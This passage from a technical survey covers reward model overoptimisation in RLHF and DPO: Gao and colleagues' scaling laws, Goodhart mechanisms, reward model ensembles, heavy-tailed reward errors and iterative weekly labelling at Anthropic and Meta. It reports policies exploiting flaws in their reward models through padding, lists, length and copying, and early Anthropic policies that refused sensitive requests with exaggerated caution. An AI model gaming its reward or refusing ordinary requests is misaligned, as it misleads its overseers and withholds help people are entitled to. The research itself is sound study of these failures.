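Training on this loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to the reference model and rejected ones less likely. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It still uses the reference model and β, so it keeps a form of the limit on drift. But the policy writes no new answers during training, so errors that appear only in its later outputs go uncorrected unless someone collects new pairs.

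*WildTrace* describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. GRPO drops PPO's value function but keeps a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The alignment tax is still a recognised problem, and *Large Language Models* cites the 2022 result that pretraining updates reduce it.

The human contribution has changed more. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) still cites Ouyang and colleagues for supervised fine-tuning, but its training examples include successful chains of reasoning, some from preliminary reinforcement learning runs. In 2022, most demonstrations were short answers written by contractors.

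Comparisons no longer have to come from people either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of language models, uses preference training mainly to improve a model's abilities, whereas earlier work used it mainly to match human preferences. Its method pairs each preferred answer with a clearly worse one, on the principle that the difference between them matters more than the quality of either. For 125,000 of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

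*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 showed more than twice as much sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, after DPO. The rate stayed high through the later reinforcement learning stage. It was lower when DPO used only the pairs judged by GPT than when it used only the pairs made from a large and a small model.

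## Simulated raters, 2022: how overoptimisation grows

Stiennon and colleagues could plot only a few points on their 2020 curve, because each one required people to compare another batch of summaries. Fitting a formula takes far more points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI got them by replacing the human raters with a large reward model, which can score any number of outputs at little expense.

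### A reward model in place of people

InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. Gao and colleagues call it the "gold" reward model because they define its score as the true reward in their experiments. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

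They then optimised a policy against each proxy. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. In some experiments they trained it with PPO, and in others they left its weights unchanged and used best-of-n sampling. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy could move freely away from its starting point. Throughout, the researchers could check the gold score as well as the proxy score, which is impossible when the true reward is in people's heads.

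They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gain in gold score, the fitted laws are

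best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α is what the gain per unit of distance would be if the proxy never got worse, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best, so these formulas might not have held beyond the data used to choose them. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n of 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

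The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and the score there is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/2β, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1 and the score there is βd.

With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.45, when d = 1.5 (2.25 nats). This corresponds to picking the best of about 25 outputs. At 9 nats, or the best of about 22,000 outputs, the gain is zero, and further selection makes the outputs worse than the starting policy's. With the same coefficients, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48, when log d = 2 (about 55 nats). The real coefficients differ between the two methods.

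The next table follows the reinforcement learning curve further, and adds a second curve with β reduced to 0.15.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score, β = 0.2 | Gain in gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 2.87 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 3.01 |

Reducing β by a quarter doubles the best achievable score and moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. At 400 nats, the policy optimised against the slightly worse reward model has lost almost all its gain. The curves are close together at 10 nats, so a short run would do little to distinguish the two reward models.

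### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model and vary only β, which fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The two columns of the table therefore resemble a smaller and a larger reward model trained on the same data.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, adding new comparisons helped more than training repeatedly on the same ones. A model that gives every output the same score has a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score after optimisation.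 Larger models did not reach the threshold much sooner, though the researchers note that other experiments at OpenAI had suggested they would.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's errors faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially for later policies, which have been far more capable than either.

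### The KL penalty as early stopping

The researchers also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but about the same gold score as policies trained without one, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. It also made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping the run early would have done.

This result fits the poor ratings of the InstructGPT policy trained without a KL penalty. That policy had probably gone past the peak. The result also means that a penalty doesn't improve the best score achievable with a reward model, so someone still has to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than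 the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, as the 2020 experiments had suggested. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

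### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, only some of which can make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of these mechanisms.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real equals

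variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average has a true reward only about 1 point above average. The true reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this kind can't explain a curve that turns downwards.

Extremal Goodhart can make the gold score fall. It includes failures caused by distribution shift, such as a reward model that keeps rewarding extra length in answers longer than any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason the score falls, and that it accounts for most of β. On this reading, a larger reward model has a smaller β because it generalises better to unfamiliar outputs.

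Causal Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might not hold for models that could.

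### What the gold model could not show

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy with 12 million parameters picked the answer it scored highest from sets of different sizes. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score, as one would expect from overoptimisation. But from 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48.

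Most people would disagree with the gold model here, but the experiment still counts the pothole answer as better because no person was asked. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but could not measure the gap between those labels and what people want. The raters who preferred copied summaries in 2019 would have looked faultless in this design, since whatever the rater prefers is correct by definition.

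The gold model may also be too easy to imitate. It shares its architecture with the proxies, so they may resemble it more than they would resemble a group of people. Its ratings are also always consistent, whereas human raters often contradict themselves. The curves rise and fall much like the one that people's judgements produced in 2020, which suggests that the general shape holds for human raters too. There is less reason to expect the coefficients to carry over.

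### What repeated labelling might add

With some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose the researchers divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on new labels before each one. Suppose also that α and β stay the same in every round, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them contribute

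R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Collecting new labels over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single round gains 1.39 and four rounds gain 4.17. The benefit is largest for long runs and for reward models with a large β, where a single round would do the most damage. None of the benefit comes from reducing the losses captured by α, such as those from random noise.

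Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds allow a peak k times as high, without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short, but they did not run the experiment. Their analysis still gives a theoretical reason why the timing of labels could matter as much as the number. Repeated rounds need people available throughout the project, so other researchers have tried to get more out of existing labels.

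### Several reward models instead of one

Averaging several reward networks had already helped in McKinney and colleagues' simulated environments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tried ensembles on openly available language models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their main proxies had 44 million. Because human raters often disagree, the team also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

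Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The researchers combined their scores in three ways:

- The mean is the average of the five scores.
- The worst case is the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

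Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth, by mistake, gives it 6. The mean is 2, so a policy optimised for the mean would prefer this answer to one that all five score at 1.5. A policy optimised for the worst-case score would prefer the other answer, because the lowest score here is 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the answer scores 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, which is lower than any individual model's score.

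With best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores removed overoptimisation when choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers. The mean also worked with clean labels, but with reversed labels its gold score eventually fell. Compared with a single reward model, all three improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, which optimises harder, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. With a single reward model they needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held the policy back considerably. Combining an ensemble with a weak penalty is better than early stopping because it raises the best score as well as preventing a fall. Going from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but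 a fifth usually made little difference.

### When all the reward models agree and are wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences collected from people. They tested ensembles on Reddit summaries, a chatbot dataset from Anthropic, and news summaries scored for factual accuracy.

The researchers suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would share errors that came from that network, so they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of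 0.8 points.

The reward models had similar test accuracy, but this hid how much they disagreed about the best outputs, which matter most when a reward model is used to select them. On the Reddit summaries and the chatbot data, two reward models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of the same 16 more than half the time. The outputs that one reward model scored highest got noticeably lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models with the same pretraining.

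Ensembles were more useful when their reward models had been pretrained separately. In a test on Reddit summaries, the best of 64 was compared with the original policy's output, and a larger reward model judged which was better. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% when it came from an ensemble whose members did not.

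However, every reward model in the ensemble wrongly rewarded some of the same changes in the policy's outputs, so there was no disagreement to penalise. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the full ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, though raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which makes errors less likely.

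Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate, but do not eliminate, reward hacking". Ensembles tend to signal uncertainty well in borderline cases, but they can be confidently wrong about outputs far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

The two sets of results are compatible. Five reward models are unlikely to learn the same wrong rule from randomly reversed labels, because the errors don't favour any particular style. A mild human preference for longer or tidier answers pushes all the models the same way, so ensembles probably look better in the experiments with gold models than they would with human raters. Neither team had people judge the final outputs, though. Eisenstein and colleagues used the larger reward model and a general-purpose language model, and the language model's judgements showed more reward hacking after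 reinforcement learning.

Later designs mainly reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), they include several scoring layers on top of one shared network, and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. Adapters worked better against reward hacking in a direct comparison. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing a network has a drawback if many of the errors that ensemble members have in common come from shared pretraining.

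### When a KL penalty cannot help at all

Ensembles are meant to improve the reward, and a KL penalty is meant to limit the damage a bad reward can do. How reliably the penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than that model.

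The condition is that the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t increases. Suppose this probability is 1/t³ under the reference model. One output in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average reward by at least 1. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014 nats.

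The same trick requires even less divergence when the outputs are more extreme. If the policy produces rewards above a million one time in a million, the average again rises by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Even a very strong penalty would have little effect on so small a divergence. If the huge rewards come from errors, and the true reward has no heavy tail of its own, people would see no improvement, because the policy gives its ordinary answers 99.9999% of the time.

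This method doesn't work when the tail is light. If the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), outputs with a reward above 1,000 are so rare that the same change adds about 1 nat of KL divergence, and using outputs further into the tail doesn't reduce that amount.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, so overoptimisation would never happen.

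They tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. Most of the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best string it found scored only 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by about 13 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy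 tail, but the danger the theorem describes did not appear in these models.

Policies still overoptimise, even though the theorem's reassuring half should apply if reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors are not independent of quality. The outputs with the most inflated scores tend to be bad ones, such as padded answers or the pleas for help in the 2020 summaries. This agrees with the extremal explanation for the falling gold score. The reassuring half of the theorem assumes independence, and that assumption seems not to hold for real reward models.

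The researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but it can distort the goal when very large rewards are real. For instance, a program that trades shares would get the same reward for a big profit as for an enormous one if both exceeded the cap.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They tried seven values of β, the coefficient that limits drift, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the posters' own.

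As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak limit on drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Overfitting from repeated passes could hardly have caused the decline, because most of the comparisons had not yet been used by then.

The cause is probably that the training problem is under-constrained, as Rafailov and colleagues argue. The DPO loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair, but the policy also assigns probabilities to answers that appear in no pair. Training can therefore widen the gap between the two answers in a pair while moving probability to answers no rater has seen.

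Larger models overoptimised less, while the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The training method also mattered. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows, so training always favours widening it. An alternative, IPO, aims for a fixed gap and penalises exceeding it. Models trained with IPO drifted less, and the largest showed little or no overoptimisation. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so longer answers were not the only cause.

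The researchers also fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates, and it described them surprisingly well. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which formula is right.

Choosing when to stop training is harder without a reward model. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was a good guide to the quality of its summaries. To find where quality peaks, a developer has to generate answers and have a person or a model judge them.

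### A guarantee for direct preference optimisation

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) claims to prevent overoptimisation by combining DPO with an ensemble. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. The policies are low-rank adapters on a shared model, which limits the computing resources needed. PEPO also changes the loss so that each policy gives a more conservative estimate of how much better the preferred answer is.

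The final policy weights each answer based on the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it. If one policy assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 and another assigns 0.01, the weight is 0.01, ignoring a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. To generate text, the program draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the weight divided by that policy's own probability. In this example, that is about 3% if the answer came from the first policy. If the program rejects the answer, it draws again, so generation slows down when the policies disagree. A faster version approximates the calculation one token at a time.

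Barla and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers are well represented in the data. Ordinary DPO can do poorly compared with such a policy unless the data also cover every other policy that training might produce. Earlier methods had guarantees similar to PEPO's, but they required access to the model that wrote the answers, or to one close to it. Developers often lack this access, for instance when they train a small model on answers from GPT-4.

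The proof applies only to the "tabular" setting, with a finite list of prompts and answers and a separate probability for each. A neural network changes its probabilities for many answers at once. In the reported experiments, PEPO beat DPO on several models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover it. The guarantee also assumes that the raters' preferences are the true goal. If all the raters slightly prefer long answers, every subset of the data will contain that preference, and taking the lowest probability will not remove it.

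### How many comparisons a given divergence needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but could not describe the effect with a neat formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, derives one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. Someone labels M pairs, and a policy then chooses a response while diverging from the base policy by at most K nats. Whatever method it uses, its average gain over the base policy can't exceed

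σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound has two parts. First, moving K nats away from a policy that is independent of the rewards can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d. Second, the number of labels limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest reward among those 2pM. With normally distributed rewards, that reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

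The smaller of the two limits applies, so the permitted divergence should grow roughly like log(pM). Permitting less leaves information in the labels unused, while permitting more cannot raise the bound and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Suppose p is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons. The useful divergence is then log(2,001), or about 7.6 nats, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. With a million comparisons these rise to 9.9 nats and 4.45σ, so ten times as many labels raise the limit on the gain by only 14%. This slow growth is not just a weakness of the proof, because Aouad and colleagues also show how to collect labels and choose responses so that the gain comes within a constant factor of the bound, even when raters make random mistakes.

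They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one proportional to M explained 57%. A curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which was better. With clean labels, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit for the larger proxies.

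No people took part in the experiments, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label gives the policy no information about responses outside the labelled pair. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, which can make each label more useful but also produces the shared errors that ensembles fail to correct.

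The proof also assumes that someone picks the pairs without any information about the rewards. This assumption fails when raters label the outputs of a policy already trained on earlier labels, because those labels have influenced what the policy writes. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of labelling to future work, so their bound does not apply to it.

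## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2: fresh human labels every week

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that retraining the reward model several times during a run could help a great deal, but they did not test this. Earlier the same year, Anthropic had tried something similar with human labels. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's latest models and chose between their replies, and about once a week the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy on the results.

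*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which mostly used models with 52 billion parameters. A worker wrote a message, saw two replies, and continued the conversation from the one they picked. In helpfulness conversations, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

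The KL penalty in these experiments was very small. With β = 0.001, it subtracted one point of reward for every 1,000 nats of drift, and the policies typically stayed below 100 nats. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

### Where two reward models part

The most reliable way to find out when a reward model stops being trustworthy is to have people compare policy snapshots from different points in training. That is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the policy's replies.

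If both scores rise together, the policy is improving in ways that both halves of the data support. If the first score rises above the second, the policy is exploiting peculiarities of the first reward model. The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first reward model gave the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust to this exploitation than smaller ones.

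Such a gap means the first score is inflated, but not necessarily that the replies are getting worse. Like an ensemble, the test can miss errors that both reward models learned from the same workers. Bai and colleagues warn about such correlated failures, which could have begun well before 150,000 samples. That figure comes from runs that limited replies to 32 tokens, so it may not apply to a chatbot that writes longer replies.

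### The weekly cycle

The researchers attributed the trouble to a lack of comparisons between very good replies. Their reward models became less accurate as the replies got better, and a policy trained to score highly will produce very good replies. They therefore collected data from progressively stronger models.

| Stage | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
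|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had been shown examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The same model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Iterated | A succession of RLHF policies, over about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

In the iterated stage, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had the workers talk to it. They added the resulting comparisons to all the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch, and repeated the process. They call this "online" training, but the labels arrived in batches between training runs, much as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

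Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so comparing them is less informative. The researchers partly solved this by letting workers talk to several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different weeks.

The later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model picked the workers' choice 74% of the time on held-out base data, 70% on best-of-n data and 67% on iterated data.

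### The same number of labels

Workers clearly preferred the iterated policies to earlier ones trained without the last stage of data. But the iterated policies also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's on the same number drawn from all three stages, about 15,000 from each. Workers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model used data from all three stages.

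The gain therefore can't have come from a larger dataset. It's harder to say how much came from labelling the current policy's replies, because only a third of the second dataset came from RLHF policies. Another third came from best-of-n, which also supplies better replies but without reinforcement learning. Another reward model trained only on base and best-of-n data would have helped to separate the two effects. The workers had also changed over the project, and the researchers think they probably got better at the job, which would favour the later data. Still, the result is consistent with the GPT-2 summaries of 2019, where raters preferred the policy trained with labels on its own outputs.

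Even with the new labels, the reward model's scores predicted considerably larger gains for the policy than workers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because, during training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the workers talked to it from the start of the conversation.

### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta also collected human labels every week. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released language models, the company gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and produced five versions of the chatbot, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

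For the early versions, the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. They later added PPO after this step.

Meta used fresh labels to counter distribution shift. The reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the chatbot improves, so before each new round of tuning the researchers collected preferences on answers from the chatbot's latest versions.

Raters often compared answers from two different versions of the model, including the previous one. This made the answers more varied and let the researchers check, without extra work, that the new version was no worse than the old.

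Replacing older data with recent data can discard examples that are still useful. Up to V3, each version learned only from answers written by the previous version, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming verse. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures.

Meta mostly used its latest reward models to choose between candidate versions, so the models were optimised against the score through selection as well as training. In case the score diverged from human preferences, the researchers also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. They had "not yet observed any such divergence", and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. This remains a guess, because *Llama 2* reports no version trained to the same point with old labels.

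The win rates against ChatGPT call for some caution because they were highest when Meta's own reward models were used as the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, it won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, so the two were about level.

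### How a new label corrects the score

Both projects depend on the same cycle. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the original model's replies is padded with empty reassurance. A set of 44,000 comparisons contains 88,000 replies, so about nine will be padded. The reward model learns almost nothing about padding from nine examples, so it could easily score padded replies too highly.

The repair then takes four steps:

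1. The policy trains against the reward model. Padded replies score highly, so they become more common, perhaps one reply in ten.
2. Raters compare the policy's replies. In 1,000 pairs, about 180 will now have one padded reply and one ordinary one.
3. Engineers retrain the reward model. Say it had scored padded replies at 3 and ordinary ones at 1, which predicts that raters will pick the padded reply 88% of the time. If they actually pick it 30% of the time, the scores that best fit these new labels put the padded reply about 0.85 below the ordinary one.
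4. The policy trains again. The padded reply has lost 2.85 points relative to the other, so with β = 1 the best policy makes it about 17 times less likely, relative to the ordinary reply, than before.

Training against the reward model is therefore also an efficient way to find its errors. Thousands more labelled replies from the original model would have included hardly any padded ones.

The cycle works best if raters see a fault before it appears in most replies. Once 99% of the policy's replies contain padding, only about 20 pairs in 1,000 compare a padded reply with an ordinary one, and comparing two padded replies can't show that padding is bad. Pairing replies from different snapshots or versions, as Anthropic and Meta did, keeps some ordinary replies in the comparisons.

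The correction covers only faults that the policy has already found, so the cycle has to continue for as long as training does.

### Mistakes that raters repeat

Step 3 works only if raters notice and dislike the padding. If they pick the padded reply 88% of the time, the reward model is predicting their choices perfectly, and retraining changes nothing.

Anthropic's workers often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links did not work, although the instructions told them to reward honesty. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check many facts. They relied on spot checks of each worker's writing and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They later found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% in the 2020 summarisation project.

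Even careful raters would miss some errors. The assistant's etymology of "gaol" was plausible but contained mistakes that most readers could not detect without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that training stops penalising errors properly once they are subtle enough. As policies improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will be subtle, so each new round of labels may correct less than the last.

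The question raters are asked can also cause problems. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. In red-teaming conversations, workers had always chosen the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it. The data therefore included examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Flat refusals scored very well and were easy for the policy to learn.

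The researchers reduced this problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. For later work, they planned to ask workers for the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. Collecting labels the same way for more weeks would not have fixed the problem, and the iterated stage included no red-teaming comparisons.

### When the policy supplies the evidence

Weekly labelling also gives the policy some influence over its own reward, because its outputs become the reward model's next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this feedback can make matters worse.

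They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing outputs. The reward model responds by fitting itself to labels on those outputs. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

The first term is the current score. The influence I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would shift if output y counted for slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The second term therefore measures how producing this output now will change the policy's scores after the next refit.

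PPO and similar algorithms use only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues claim that this leads to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting data reinforces the errors. They propose adding an approximation of the second term to the reward. In the simplest case, the correction for an output is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the output's true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the output's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones.

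In the first test, the policy had to find the peak of a known function in ten dimensions, with a small neural network as the reward model. Under ordinary retraining, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached the peak and stayed there. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the correction uses U. Adding the correction moves the reward part of the way from the reward model's score to the true value, which ordinary RLHF does not have.

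The set-up also differs from Anthropic's in how long it kept data, which probably matters. Anthropic kept all its comparisons, whereas this reward model kept only its latest 50 examples and received five new ones per round, so each example disappeared after ten rounds. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true function, perhaps because such a model can correct its scores in one region only by distorting them in another. Increasing the capacity could make ordinary retraining work much better.

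The second test used a language model with 1 billion parameters. A copy of the same model, with its weights frozen, acted as the rater, and Gauthier and colleagues trained only the last layer of the reward model. They then had another language model compare the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The policy with the correction beat the ordinary one by 440 to 256, with 121 ties, but its training had again used the rater's preferences to choose which answers to learn from.

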